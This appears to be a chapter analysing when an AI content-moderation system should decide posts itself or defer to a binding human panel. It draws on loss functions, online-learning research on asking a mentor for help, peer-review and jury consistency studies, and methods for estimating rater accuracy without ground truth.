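The loss can also depend on which mistake the AI makes. Suppose the loss is 5 for keeping a post the panel would have removed and 1 for removing a post it would have kept. The AI should then keep a post if the chance that the panel would remove it is below 2%, remove it if the chance is above 90%, and defer in between. If no panel were available and the chance were 30%, the AI should remove the post even though the panel would probably have kept it, because the expected loss is 0.70 for removing it and 1.50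 for keeping it.

When the verdict is the standard of correctness, higher stakes can only favour the panel. Under the standard loss, they can also favour the AI, because they multiply the expert's errors as well. For the slang in the earlier table that baffles everyone, the AI was right 60% of the time and the expert 55%. With severity s and c = 0.05, the expected loss is 0.40s if the AI decides and 0.45s + 0.05 if it defers, so the AI's advantage grows with s.

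The panel's verdicts don't give a value for s. A sitting produces "remove" without indicating how bad it would have been to keep the post. And if "wrong" means only "not what the panel would have decided", it is hard to see how one mismatch could be five times as wrong as another. I think the best answer is that s measures consequences, which don't depend on the verdict. One user may lose a joke to a wrong removal, and another may lose the account they sell their goods through. But whoever sets s largely determines which posts reach the panel, and a platform could keep a whole category away from it by giving that category a low weight. One way to prevent this is to let the panel set the weights in a separate sitting.

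### What drops out of the loss

Under the standard loss, an AI that is a better judge than the expert should decide. When the panel's verdict is the standard, the AI's understanding of harassment is useful only for predicting that verdict. Suppose an AI recognises a slur that members of a minority use affectionately among themselves, but is 97% sure that the panel will take it for abuse and remove the post. The AI should then remove the post under the verdict loss, although it should keep it under the standard loss, which scores decisions against a true label.

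Choosing the wrong loss can also waste sittings. Suppose the slang posts do have true labels, but engineers train the AI on verdicts, which it can't forecast well for these posts. It will send all of them to the panel. With c = 0.05, the loss on 1,000 posts is then 450 for the panel's errors plus 50 for its sittings, compared with 400 for the AI's errors if it had decided them itself.

The convening cost c also matters much more when the panel's verdict is the standard. The AI's only reason to decide a post when it is unsure of the verdict is then to save the panel's time. Under the standard rule, the AI should decide wherever it is more accurate than the expert, even if the loss ignores the expert's time. If a platform lowers its estimate of c from 0.10 to 0.05, every post with a forecast between 90% and 95% moves to the panel. If the platform has a fixed number of sittings instead, it should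 rank posts by severity times reversal probability. Under the standard loss, the ranking also depended on how accurate the panel was on each kind of post.

With s = 1, the expected loss under the best rule is the smaller of the reversal probability and c, and neither measures how good the procedure's verdicts are. Suppose a panel removes every post by members of one faction and keeps all the others. The AI can forecast its verdicts perfectly, so the loss is 0. Now suppose the procedure is a coin toss with c = 0.001. The AI can't forecast the toss, but it can defer on every post, for a loss of 0.001 each. The careful panel in the batch of 1,000 posts produced an average loss of 0.037. Ranking the three procedures by this loss would put the bigoted panel first, the coin second and the careful panel last.

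A model trained on bad labels has a similar problem under the standard loss, but an engineer can discover bad labels by checking them against the facts. When the verdict is the standard of correctness, there is nothing to check it against. People therefore have to choose and justify the procedure on other grounds before the loss is useful, and a falling loss is not evidence that the platform is making better decisions.

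### Void sittings

A sitting that breaks the panel's own rules is void, and the case needs another one. If each sitting has a chance v of being void, independently of the others, the panel needs 1 / (1 − v) sittings on average to produce a valid verdict. The expected cost of deferring is therefore

c / (1 − v).

With c = 0.10 and v = 0.2, this is 0.125, and the dividing line falls from 90% to 87.5%. A post with an 88% forecast has a reversal probability of 0.12. It goes to the panel if every sitting is valid, but the AI decides it if one sitting in five is void.

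This formula assumes that a void sitting costs as much as a valid one. If the clerk typically notices the problem halfway through, the expected cost is 0.1125. The platform might also let the AI's answer stand after a void sitting instead of reconvening the panel. The expected loss from deferring is then c plus v times the reversal probability, which is less than the reversal probability exactly when the reversal probability exceeds c / (1 − v). So the threshold is the same whether or not the panel reconvenes.

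The chance of a void sitting may vary between cases. If several members have quarrelled with a well-known user, sittings on that user's posts might be void half the time, and the fee for deferring would be 0.20. The fee, and therefore the threshold, then has to vary from case to case.

One awkward effect of the adjustment is that the AI defers less as the panel becomes more disorderly. At v = 0.8, the loss from deferring is 0.50. The reversal probability on a yes-or-no question is never above 0.5, so with s = 1 the AI would send the panel no cases. A platform could avoid hearing from its panel by leaving seats empty, so it should report v openly and try to reduce it, as well as including it in the loss from deferring.

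Sometimes nobody notices the breach and the improper verdict stands. Because of this, the loss from deferring again includes a small expert error term. It equals the probability that a sitting was improper without anyone noticing, multiplied by the probability that a proper sitting would have decided differently. If these are 5% and 30%, the term adds 0.015 to the loss.

### Learning from a mentor who is the standard

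The verdict-based rule needs a forecast of the verdict, but a new panel has no past verdicts to base one on. *Online learning* is the study of algorithms that decide cases one after another and improve as they go. Some of this research measures the algorithm against a person it can consult, so that person sets the standard, as the panel does.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, study an imitator that learns to act like a human demonstrator. The imitator starts with a list of candidate models of the demonstrator and updates their probabilities whenever it sees the demonstrator act. At each step it considers only the most probable models, using a cutoff that the designers choose. It takes each possible action with the lowest probability that any of these models gives to that action, and it asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability.

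Suppose that two models of the panel remain, and one gives a post a 97% chance of removal while the other gives it 90%. The imitator takes each action with the lower of the two models' probabilities, so it removes the post with probability 0.90 and keeps it with probability 0.03. It asks with the remaining probability of 0.07. If both models give a 70% chance of removal, the probabilities of removing and keeping add up to 100%, so the imitator never asks. It removes a random 70% of such posts and keeps the rest.

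The verdict-based rule sends every 70/30 post to the panel, while the imitator asks only when it doesn't yet know the frequencies. This is because Cohen and colleagues want the imitator to choose each action as often as the demonstrator would, and they allow the demonstrator's choices to be random. If the panel were random in this way, the imitator's answers would differ from the panel's verdicts on 42% of the 70/30 posts. Always removing these posts would give a 30% mismatch, and a sitting adds only 0.10 to the loss, so the imitator does badly under the verdict loss.

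Cohen and colleagues prove that the sum of the cubes of the asking probabilities has a finite expected value, so the imitator asks less and less often, though perhaps never stops. With high probability, the true model stays among those that the imitator treats as plausible, and when it does, the imitator's behaviour converges to the demonstrator's. They also bound the probability of any event that would be very unlikely if the demonstrator were acting, such as a disaster that a competent person would avoid.

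In the toy example, a travel agent picks restaurant features for three fussy clients, who quit if the recommendations stop fitting their tastes. The imitator starts with about half a million models of the agent. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked the agent for help about 487 times per run, and no client quit. About three steps in eight involve a request, so it asked for help on about 4% of requests. The theoretical bound guarantees nothing over 32,768 steps, because it contains the inverse of the cutoff, cubed, which is 10⁴² for the example's cutoff of 10⁻¹⁴.

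The method also requires the true demonstrator to be on the list of candidate models, which Cohen and colleagues acknowledge is often unrealistic. The bound on unlikely events further assumes that the world responds to an action in the same way whoever chose it. The bound would not apply if, for example, a platform's users accepted a removal by the panel but appealed against the same removal by an AI.

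Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, consider an agent that can ask a mentor for help. The agent's payoff in each round is its chance of avoiding catastrophe, meaning irreparable harm, in that round, and the product of the payoffs is its chance of avoiding catastrophe in every round. The agent never observes its payoffs and learns only from the mentor's answers. Its *regret* is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe in every round minus its own. The mentor is the benchmark but does not define what is safe. If both the mentor and the agent are sure to cause a catastrophe, the agent has no regret.

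Their agent asks the mentor at random with a small probability in each round. It also asks whenever the mentor has not given its proposed answer in a similar earlier case. This relies on an assumption called *local generalization*, which says that using the mentor's answer to a similar case increases the loss by at most a constant times the distance between the cases.

If the mentor's policy belongs to a class that ordinary online learning can handle, both the regret and the share of rounds with a question go to zero as the number of rounds grows. Without that restriction, Plaut and colleagues prove that any agent whose share of rounds with a question goes to zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. That share can also fall very slowly. Over a million rounds, with the settings in their main theorem, the agent asks at random in 10% of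 rounds if one number describes each case, and in 72% if ten numbers do.

They also prove a negative result that applies directly when the verdict is the standard of correctness. Suppose the payoff is 1 if the agent's answer matches the mentor's and 0 otherwise. Local generalization would then require any two cases with different answers to be at least some fixed distance apart, but borderline cases of harassment can be closer than that. Without local generalization, an agent that asks the mentor in a vanishing share of rounds is almost certain to make at least one mismatch in the worst case, and a single payoff of zero makes the product of all the payoffs zero.

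The verdict loss adds mismatches instead of multiplying payoffs, so it penalizes mistakes much less. In the proof, the mentor says yes in only one of many equal sections of the input range, and the agent doesn't know which. With a million posts and 10,000 questions, there would be about 100,000 sections, and about ten posts would fall in that one. An AI that never found it would make about ten mistakes, which would add 10 to the loss, while its 10,000 questions would add 1,000 at c = 0.10. Plaut and colleagues' bound on the number of mismatches doesn't depend on local generalization, so this part of their guarantee still holds under the verdict loss. The negative result matters for posts where the platform can't tolerate even one mismatch. For those, s is enormous, and the verdict-based rule also sends every doubtful post to the panel.

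| Method | When it asks | What its results bound or minimise | A 70/30 post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict-based rule | Severity times reversal probability exceeds the convening cost | Expected reversals plus convening costs | Always defers (s = 1, c = 0.10) |
| Cohen and colleagues | With the probability left over when its models of the demonstrator disagree | Asking, distance from the demonstrator's behaviour, and the chance of events unlikely under the demonstrator | Never asks if its models agree on 70/30 |
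| Plaut and colleagues | At random, or if no similar case supports its answer | Regret against the mentor, and the number of questions | Does not arise, because the mentor's policy is fixed |

Neither online method includes a penalty for asking. Their guarantees limit how often the agent asks, because the methods are designed to produce an agent that eventually manages alone. An AI that follows the verdict-based rule will instead keep sending 70/30 posts to the panel forever. But it will never ask about a post that it wrongly forecasts at 97/3, so it has no way to discover its mistake. Plaut and colleagues' agent would eventually discover it, because it asks some questions at random.

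The negative results concern cases that arrive independently of the agent's decisions. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) covers situations where irreversible decisions affect what comes next. It gives an algorithm whose regret and number of questions both grow more slowly than the number of rounds under standard online learning assumptions.

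### Asking without following the answer

In all of these methods, an agent that asks an expert also does what the expert says. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, separate the two steps. Their learner has its own prediction of some quantity, such as tomorrow's temperature, and can pay an expert for another. Before paying, it fixes a correction function, which it then applies to the expert's answer. If a weather model's forecast is always two degrees too high, using it unchanged gives a squared error of 4 every day, but subtracting two degrees makes it perfect. An inaccurate expert can therefore be worth paying if its errors are predictable.

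The learner has to learn the correction while deciding which expert to consult. An expert may look useless at first only because the correction is still poor, and if the learner stops consulting that expert, it gets no more data with which to improve the correction. Montreuil and colleagues' algorithm allows for this when it estimates an expert's value. On four test streams, it had a lower average cost, counting both prediction error and fees, than seven methods that use experts' answers unchanged. On weather data from Jena, the cost was 3.73, against 4.02 for the best of the seven. When they raised the fee fiftyfold, the share of rounds in which the algorithm consulted an expert fell from 96% to 0.1%.

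None of this helps if the panel's verdict is the standard. The correction function learns from the difference between the outcome and the expert's answer, which is always zero when the verdict is the outcome, so the best correction leaves the verdict unchanged. Montreuil and colleagues also assume that the learner sees the outcome in every round, whether or not it consulted an expert, but a verdict exists only if the panel sits. And they assume that consulting an expert doesn't affect the outcome, but convening a panel creates the outcome.

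If the panel's verdict is binding but fallible, the platform can't correct it, even when a correction would be valuable. Suppose that the panel is wrong 80% of the time on one recognisable kind of post. If its answers were only advice, the platform could do the opposite and be right 80% of the time. Since the platform must follow them, the AI should avoid asking the panel about such posts. The standard loss assumes that the system uses the expert's answer unchanged, which is a simplification for most experts but accurate for a binding panel.

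The option remains if the AI does something short of calling a sitting, such as informally polling a few panel members to improve its forecast of the verdict. The poll is then the expert's answer and the verdict is the outcome, so the two are separate again. Take the 70/30 post, where a sitting adds a loss of 0.10. Suppose a poll adds a loss of 0.02 and is equally likely to move the chance of removal to 97% or to 43%. At 97% the AI removes the post, with an expected loss of 0.03. At 43% it calls a sitting. The expected total is 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.03 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.085, which is less than the 0.10 from going straight to the panel. But the assumption that asking doesn't affect the outcome may fail here as well, because members who have given the AI an opinion may stick to it when they sit.

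## When a second sitting would decide differently

Under the verdict loss, the AI incurs a loss on a post whenever the panel would have decided it differently. This assumes that the panel would have reached one particular verdict. Suppose the platform draws eleven members by lot for each sitting from a pool of several thousand users. One group of eleven might remove an ironic insult between football fans, and another might keep it. Even the same eleven might decide differently if someone else spoke first. Before a sitting, each verdict has only some probability, and these probabilities make up the *verdict distribution*, π. For a yes-or-no question, π is the probability of a yes. Here that is the share of sittings that would remove the post, however the panel combines its members' votes.

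Nobody can reliably match the one sitting the platform would have held. Cohen and colleagues' imitator gives each verdict as often as sittings do. Under the verdict loss, the AI does better to always give the more frequent verdict, though that will still often differ from what a real sitting decides.

A 70% forecast can also describe two different kinds of post. In the first, 70% of sittings would remove the post, so a second sitting would often contradict the one before it. In the second, every sitting would reach the same verdict, but the AI is only 70% sure that the verdict is removal, because it lacks some fact that all the members would notice. The expected verdict loss is the same for both, and minimizing it at c = 0.10 means sending both to the panel.

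### Two committees for one paper

The best evidence on repeated sittings comes from NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference that accepts or rejects papers on the advice of volunteer reviewers. A committee's decision settles whether a paper is accepted, much as the panel's decision settles removal, although committees also check for factual problems, such as a mistake in a proof.

Two chairs of the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, describe how they picked about 170 of 1,678 submissions at random and had two committees judge each one. They split the reviewers into two groups at random and divided the area chairs, who oversee the reviewers, by hand, so that both groups had the expertise they needed. Authors replied to each committee separately. Before seeing the results, one chair guessed that the committees would split on 25% of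 the papers and the other guessed 20%. In the end 166 papers went through both committees, which split on 43 of them. (The chairs' report prints this as 25.0%, but 43 out of 166 is 25.9%.)

The chairs repeated the experiment in 2021, when the conference had grown more than fivefold. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report on 882 papers in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* This time the committees did not know that a paper had a duplicate.

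| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the comparison | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accept | 22 | 99 |
| Both committees reject | 101 | 462 |
| Committees split | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Authors withdrew the paper after the first reviews | left out | 118 |
| Acceptances that the other committee contradicted | 49% | 51% |

The last row, which surprised researchers, shows that about half of the accepted papers would have been different if the conference had rerun its process with other people. The committees still split on only 23% of papers because most papers are rejected, and committees agree easily on many of those. If each committee had accepted 22.7% of the papers at random, they would have split on 35.1%, so the real committees disagreed about a third less often than chance would predict.

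The 23.0% split rate includes the 118 withdrawn papers as agreements, although no committee finished judging them. Without them, the rate is 203 out of 764, or 26.6%. Some authors wrote careful replies only to the committee that seemed likelier to accept, and for 50 papers they commented only on the copy with the higher scores. This probably made the two committees disagree slightly more often.

Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the area chairs of the split papers what had happened. In 48% of the answers, the area chair said the paper could have gone either way. In another 45% they stood by their own committee, and in 7% they thought the other committee was right. The answers covered 99 of the 203 papers, and Beygelzimer and colleagues suspect that the more diligent area chairs replied. Some splits arose because one committee missed an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work that the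 other had found, which is an error in the ordinary sense. The platform's panel would make the same kind of error if it never learned that the two users were old friends.

Cortes and Lawrence traced much of the inconsistency to the reviewers. They modelled each score as the sum of a part shared by all the paper's reviewers, the reviewer's habit of scoring high or low, and the reviewer's own opinion of the paper. After they removed the habit, the shared part and the personal opinion had almost equal variance (1.28 and 1.27). In their simulation with three reviewers per paper, a second committee accepted about 63% of the papers the first had accepted. The observed figure was about 50%, which is within the margin of error given how few papers were accepted. More reviewers per paper would raise the agreement, but each added reviewer would raise it by less.

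### The same jury twice

At NeurIPS, different people judged the same paper, whereas in *Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?* (Hu, Whiting and Bernstein, 2021) the same people judged two similar cases. Each online jury discussed one case by text and later met again to discuss the other, under new pseudonyms so that members would not realise they had already deliberated together. Earlier research had suggested that the first few remarks would sway a group one way in one sitting and the other way in the next. But the juries were as consistent as individuals, partly because of group polarization, in which discussion strengthened whatever majority the group began with.

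According to the legal commentary site JD Supra, the study had 1,403 participants and 259 online trials, and juries matched their earlier decision about 63% of the time. When the researchers combined individual answers without any discussion, the match fell to about 46%. Two sittings on an identical yes-or-no case must agree at least half the time on average. If π is the chance of a yes, the chance of agreement is π² + (1 − π)², which is never below 0.5. The 46% must therefore come from sampling noise, differences between the paired cases or a task with more than two answers. The 63% also mixes the jury's own inconsistency with real differences between the cases, so it can't be used to estimate how often a jury would contradict itself.

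*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) compares both kinds of repetition, though for single judges. In pairs of similar but not identical cases, most judges matched their own decision 60% to 80% of the time, while two different judges matched about 50% of the time and at most about 60%. The gap suggests that the choice of judge matters as well as the day. A platform with a fixed panel would probably get more repeatable verdicts than one that draws new members for each post, so π has no definite value until someone specifies what may vary between sittings.

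Very little evidence of this kind exists for citizens' juries and assemblies, because organisers nearly always convene one body per question. The closest case is a set of three Scottish juries on onshore wind farms, studied in *Experts and evidence* (Roberts et al., 2020). The organisers deliberately chose three different places: one had wind farms nearby, one had plans for them and one had neither. Any difference between the juries' conclusions would therefore reflect the place as well as the chance selection of jurors. The juries also drew up principles for deciding about wind farms instead of voting yes or no, so there is no split between yes and no votes to compare. The effort of organising juries is probably one reason why such experiments are rare. The report by ClimateXChange (2023), the Scottish research centre behind the project, has a chapter on organising the juries, which covers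 the difficulty of assembling a board to oversee them.

### The AI against a second sitting

Suppose the AI knows that a post has π = 0.7. It removes the post, and a sitting would contradict it 30% of the time. Now let a second sitting take the AI's place. It contradicts the first if the first removes the post and the second keeps it, which has probability 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, or if the reverse happens, which has the same probability. The two sittings therefore disagree 42% of the time. In general,

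chance that the best forecast misses a sitting = min(π, 1 − π)

chance that a second sitting misses it = 2π(1 − π).

Let m be the smaller of π and 1 − π. The first expression is then m, and the second is m × 2(1 − m). Since 1 − m is at least one half, 2(1 − m) is at least 1, so the second sitting misses at least as often as the AI. They tie only when the verdict is certain (m = 0) or a toss-up (m = 0.5). In between, the second sitting misses more often because it sometimes gives the less likely verdict, which the AI never does.

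A platform auditing its AI should therefore expect some reversals even if the AI predicts the panel as well as possible. Suppose the platform convenes the panel on 1,000 posts that the AI has already decided, and the panel reverses 300 of them. If all the posts had π = 0.7, no forecaster could have expected to do better, and a second panel would have reversed the first about 420 times. The 300 reversals don't show that the AI does worse than the procedure. A fair benchmark is the rate at which two sittings disagree on the same posts, and measuring it requires a second sitting on some of them.

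The AI beats the benchmark only if it knows π for each post. Suppose that half the posts of some kind have π = 0.95 and the other half have π = 0.05, and the AI can't tell them apart. Whatever it answers, it disagrees with 50% of the verdicts, but a second sitting disagrees with only 9.5%, because the panel members can tell the posts apart. So an AI that disagrees with the panel more often than the panel disagrees with itself is missing something that panels reliably detect.

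Matching the benchmark is weak evidence that the AI is any good, however. An AI that rejected every NeurIPS paper without reading it would have disagreed with one 2021 committee on 22.7% of the papers, and the second committee disagreed with the first on 23.0%. In 2014 the figures were 26.2% and 25.9%. The AI does about as well as the second committee because most papers are rejected, but it mismatches every paper that the first committee accepted, while the second committee agreed on about half of those. A platform should therefore compute the benchmark separately for posts that the panel removed and posts that it kept. Overall disagreement can also be low when committees rarely agree on which papers to pick. If the 2021 conference had accepted only the papers that committees marked for talks, the committees would have disagreed on just 48 of the 882 papers, or 5.4%, but only 3 papers would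 have been picked by both, out of 29 picked by one committee and 25 by the other.

Two sittings per case also can't show how π varies between cases. The 2021 results roughly fit a scenario in which 46% of papers had a 50% chance of acceptance and the rest had none. They fit equally well a scenario in which 21% of papers had a 71% chance and the others had a 10% chance. In both scenarios, the acceptance rate and the split rate are each about 23%. But an AI that knew every paper's π would wrongly predict 23% of decisions in the first scenario and 14% in the second. With a convening cost of 0.15, it would send 46% of papers to a committee in the first and 21% in the second. A platform would need three or more sittings on the same posts to tell such scenarios apart.

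Whatever the mix, the best forecast misses at least half as often as a second sitting disagrees with the first, because 2(1 − m) is at most 2. For the 2021 committees, it misses at least 11.5% of the time. If an AI's mismatch rate on new cases were well below half the rate at which sittings disagree, the most likely explanation would be that the members had seen the AI's answer before they voted.

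### Deferring a toss-up

On a yes-or-no question, the reversal probability is highest at π = 0.5. The verdict loss there is 0.50 if the AI decides and 0.10 if it defers, so deferral reduces the loss more than at any other value of π. A platform that ranks posts by reversal probability would fill its calendar with posts on which either verdict is about equally likely.

Whether deferral produces a real saving depends on which sitting's verdict is the standard. The verdict loss scores a deferred post against the sitting that decided it, so that sitting's verdict always counts as correct. If the AI and the sitting were both scored against a further sitting on the same post, the AI would disagree with it with probability min(π, 1 − π). The first sitting would disagree with it with probability 2π(1 − π), and deferral would also add c to the loss. The table gives the saving from deferral under both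 ways of scoring, with c = 0.10.

| π | AI misses a sitting | Second sitting misses it | Saving if the sitting held is the standard | Saving if a further sitting is the standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.030 | 0.058 | −0.07 | −0.128 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0 | −0.18 |
| 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.20 | −0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.10 |

In the last column, an AI that knows π should never defer. The case for sending toss-ups to the procedure depends entirely on the claim that the actual sitting settles the matter and hypothetical sittings don't count. Rawls's requirement that people actually carry out the procedure supports this claim, most strongly at π = 0.5, where a forecast gives no reason to prefer either verdict.

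An AI would also break near-ties the same way every time. Out of 1,000 posts with π = 0.51, separate panels would remove about 510, but the AI would remove all 1,000. If those posts came mostly from one group of users, that group would bear most of the roughly 490 extra removals. Cortes and Lawrence make a similar point about peer review. Two committees that accepted papers for having many references would be consistent with each other but wrong, and if errors are bound to happen, varied errors at least don't fall on the same kind of paper every time. The legal scholar Heather Gerken argued that variation among juries is, within limits, a virtue. According to a law review article by Abramson, she saw it as a check on the inegalitarian tendencies of majority rule, because the racial composition of juries differs from case to case.

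But variety doesn't require a panel. The AI could draw a random number and remove 51% of those posts without convening anyone. It would then mismatch a sitting 2π(1 − π) of the time, exactly as a second sitting would. Someone who still wants the panel to decide must care about who makes the choice, or about what happens during the sitting. Users may care who makes the choice. Germann et al. (2022), in *Scaling Up*, studied mini-publics, which are small groups of citizens who deliberate on a public question. People thought a decision process fairer, and accepted an unwelcome decision more readily, when a mini-public had taken part. The effect largely disappeared when the final decision ignored its recommendation, so a platform would gain little from a panel that had no influence on the AI's choice. People might also be less impressed by a mini-public if they knew that a second one might well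 have decided the opposite, and the study did not single out such cases.

The deliberation may matter too, because a case that is a toss-up to an observer need not be one to the members. They hear both users and weigh reasons, and different panels may find different reasons persuasive. The user who loses gets a hearing and perhaps an explanation. But π = 0.5 means that, over many sittings, this deliberation favours neither answer. The verdict could still have authority on Estlund's account, where authority depends on the procedure as a whole, but that account gives little reason to hold one more sitting on this post.

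The case against the sitting is stronger when the same kind of post keeps coming back. Two users who posted the same joke could get opposite verdicts depending on which eleven people turned up, and most people want like cases treated alike. *How representative is it really?*, a published correspondence on choosing citizens by lot, holds that a group's composition changes how it votes, so organisers should average over several samples or start with a larger one. On a post with π = 0.7, the majority of three sittings would remove it 78% of the time, up from 70%, at three times the convening cost. At π = 0.5, the chance of removal stays at 50% whether the majority is taken over three sittings or thirty-one.

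Sittings spent on toss-ups also leave fewer for other posts. Suppose the AI forecasts 50% for two posts. One is a true toss-up, and on the other every panel would agree, but the AI can't tell which way. The verdict loss ranks them equally. If a further sitting is the standard, convening the panel doesn't reduce the expected loss on the first post, even before counting the panel's cost, but reduces it by 0.50 on the second. A platform with two hundred sittings a month could favour the second kind, but a single past verdict on each post doesn't show which posts those are. The platform would need repeated sittings on some posts, or some other sign of how far people would disagree.

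The panel can deal with recurring toss-ups more efficiently by settling each kind of post once. At c = 0.10, a thousand separate sittings on the same joke are as bad as 100 wrong decisions, while one sitting that sets a rule for the joke is as bad as 0.10 of a wrong decision. If later panels follow the rule and the AI can recognise the joke, the next thousand posts would no longer have π = 0.5.

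## Estimating a procedure's error when the truth is never seen

Some posts have a correct answer that nobody observes. A user who writes "see you after the match" to a rival fan either meant to frighten him or didn't. The panel can get this wrong, so the standard loss applies, and the AI needs to know how likely the panel is to be right. But the platform has no true labels to compare the panel's verdicts with, so it has to estimate that probability another way.

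Criminal courts have the same problem. DNA tests have proved some juries wrong, even in death penalty cases, but the trials in which the truth comes out are too few and too unusual to give an error rate for the rest.

### Two verdicts on the same trial

Spencer (2006), in *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts*, showed that a second opinion on each trial is enough to estimate how often juries are right, without assuming that either opinion is correct. For the second opinion, the judge records the verdict he or she would have given without a jury.

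Let q be the chance that the jury is right. Suppose that the judge has the same chance, and that an error by one makes an error by the other no more likely. The two then agree if both are right, which has probability q², or if both are wrong, which has probability (1 − q)². The agreement rate is

a = q² + (1 − q)²,

and solving for q gives

q = ½ × (1 ± √(2a − 1)).

At a = 0.77 the square root is 0.735, so q is either 0.87 or 0.13. Both values give the same agreement rate, because a judge and jury who were each wrong 87% of the time would agree as often as a pair who were each right 87% of the time. Spencer takes the higher value.

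A cruder bound needs neither assumption. The two verdicts differ in 23% of trials, and one of them must be wrong each time, so the less accurate of the two errs in at least 11.5% of trials.

The figure of 0.77 comes from a study by the US National Center for State Courts, which collected both verdicts in 290 felony trials in 2000 and 2001. The figure leaves out trials in which the jury could not agree.

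| | Jury acquitted | Jury convicted |
|---|---|---|
| Judge would have acquitted | 12.8% | 5.5% |
| Judge would have convicted | 17.6% | 64.1% |

If judge and jury had each convicted at random, at their own usual rates, they would still have agreed on 62% of trials. Kalven and Zeisel's *The American Jury*, which covered more than 3,500 trials in the 1950s, found 80% agreement, for which the formula gives an accuracy of 0.89. Hannaford-Agor, Eisenberg and colleagues, in *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases*, call the two agreement rates essentially the same, although the trials were almost 50 years apart.

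The sample doesn't represent American courts. The researchers chose Los Angeles and Washington, D.C. because they often had hung juries, Maricopa County in Arizona because it had a procedure for avoiding them, and the Bronx because it had many cases. Spencer (2007), in *On Measuring the Balance between Wrongful Convictions and Wrongful Acquittals*, adds that some courts refused to take part, partly for fear that jurors' answers would help convicted defendants appeal. The judges' verdicts were also only answers to a survey question. He therefore applies his estimates only to these 290 trials.

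### Why 87% is probably too high

Judge and jury hear the same witnesses and live in the same community, so they often make the same mistake. Suppose a convincing liar misleads both of them in 10% of trials, and in the other 90% each is right 87% of the time, independently. They agree in all of the first group and 77.4% of the second, or 79.6% of trials overall. From this the formula gives q = 0.885, but the jury is right in only 78% of trials. Without the liars, both figures would be 87%.

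Spencer calculated how much shared errors by judge and jury could change his estimate of the jury's accuracy. If shared errors add 6.5 percentage points to the agreement rate, the estimate falls from 0.87 to 0.82, and if they add 13.7 points, it falls to 0.76. If the judge is 10 points more accurate than the jury, the estimate is again 0.82. The estimate could also be too low, for example if juries tend to react against the verdict they think the judge wants, but he considers that the exception.

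He also fitted a more detailed model, which used the judges' and jurors' ratings of how strong the evidence was. It put the jury's accuracy at 83% to 85% and the judge's at 87% or 88%. In the version he preferred, juries convicted 25% of the defendants who were truly not guilty and acquitted 14% of the guilty. The first figure is fragile. When Spencer left out five trials in which the jury had called the evidence weak and convicted anyway, it fell to 17%. (His sentence attributes these figures to judges, but they match the jury's column in his results.)

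It is also unclear what a jury has to get right. A jury that acquits a guilty man because the prosecution proved too little has followed the law but got the facts wrong. Spencer would like the hidden "true state" in his model to mean whether the defendant did it, but he concedes that it is probably a mixture of that and whether the prosecution proved it. Hannaford-Agor and colleagues found that judges need less evidence than juries to convict, so some of the 23% disagreement may reflect different ideas of reasonable doubt rather than mistakes about what happened.

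### Three or more raters

With two raters there is one agreement rate and there are two unknown accuracies, which is why Spencer had to assume that they were equal. A third rater, such as a retired judge sitting in the courtroom, gives three agreement rates for three unknowns. Write e for a rater's accuracy doubled, minus 1, so that e is 0 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who is always right. If the raters err independently, raters 1 and 2 agree with probability (1 + e₁e₂) / 2, and it follows that

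e₁² = (2a₁₂ − 1)(2a₁₃ − 1) / (2a₂₃ − 1).

Suppose the panel agrees with a senior moderator on 74% of posts and with a group of trained volunteers on 66%, while the moderator and the volunteers agree on 62%. Then e₁² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so e₁ = 0.8 and the panel is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for the moderator and 70% for the volunteers.

This assumes that each rater errs equally often on both kinds of post, which Spencer's figures for juries contradict. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, dropped that assumption. They were concerned with patient records, where observers make mistakes and the patient's true response may not be available. Their method, which software such as Toloka's *DawidSkene* still implements, goes back and forth between two estimates:

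1. Guess the answer to each case, for instance from the share of raters who chose it.
2. Treat the guesses as true, and estimate how common each answer is and how often each rater gives each wrong answer.
3. Use those error rates to recalculate the probability of each answer in each case.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

In the third step, a reliable rater can outweigh a majority. Suppose one rater is right 90% of the time, two others are each right 60% of the time, and half of all posts deserve removal. If the first says "remove" and the other two say "keep", removal has a weight of 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 and keeping has a weight of 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036, so there is an 80% chance that removal is correct.

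The method still assumes that the raters' errors are independent. With three raters and a yes-or-no question, there are eight patterns of answers and so seven free frequencies. The model also has seven unknowns, two error rates for each rater and the share of cases whose answer is yes. It can therefore fit almost any data, which leaves no way to test independence. A second solution, in which every correct answer is reversed and every rater is usually wrong, fits equally well. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), which applies the model to panels of AI judges, chooses the solution that agrees with the majority.

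A platform can't simply use the panel's eleven members as the raters. Discussion makes their votes dependent, as Rawls warned, and votes taken before discussion would measure the members' individual accuracy, not the panel's.

### Agreement in place of labels

Machine learning researchers have used agreement in the same way, to make up for missing or inadequate labels. In *When Annotators Disagree*, Bucarelli, Purificato and colleagues use how often annotators agree to estimate how noisy a set of labels is, which is close to Spencer's idea.

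De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, studied a child abuse hotline where call workers decide which reports to investigate. Models for such hotlines learn to predict whether the authorities will remove the child from the home. That outcome is recorded, but it leaves out children whom a visit or other help would protect. De-Arteaga and colleagues therefore train on the workers' decisions where the workers are consistent, and on the recorded outcome elsewhere.

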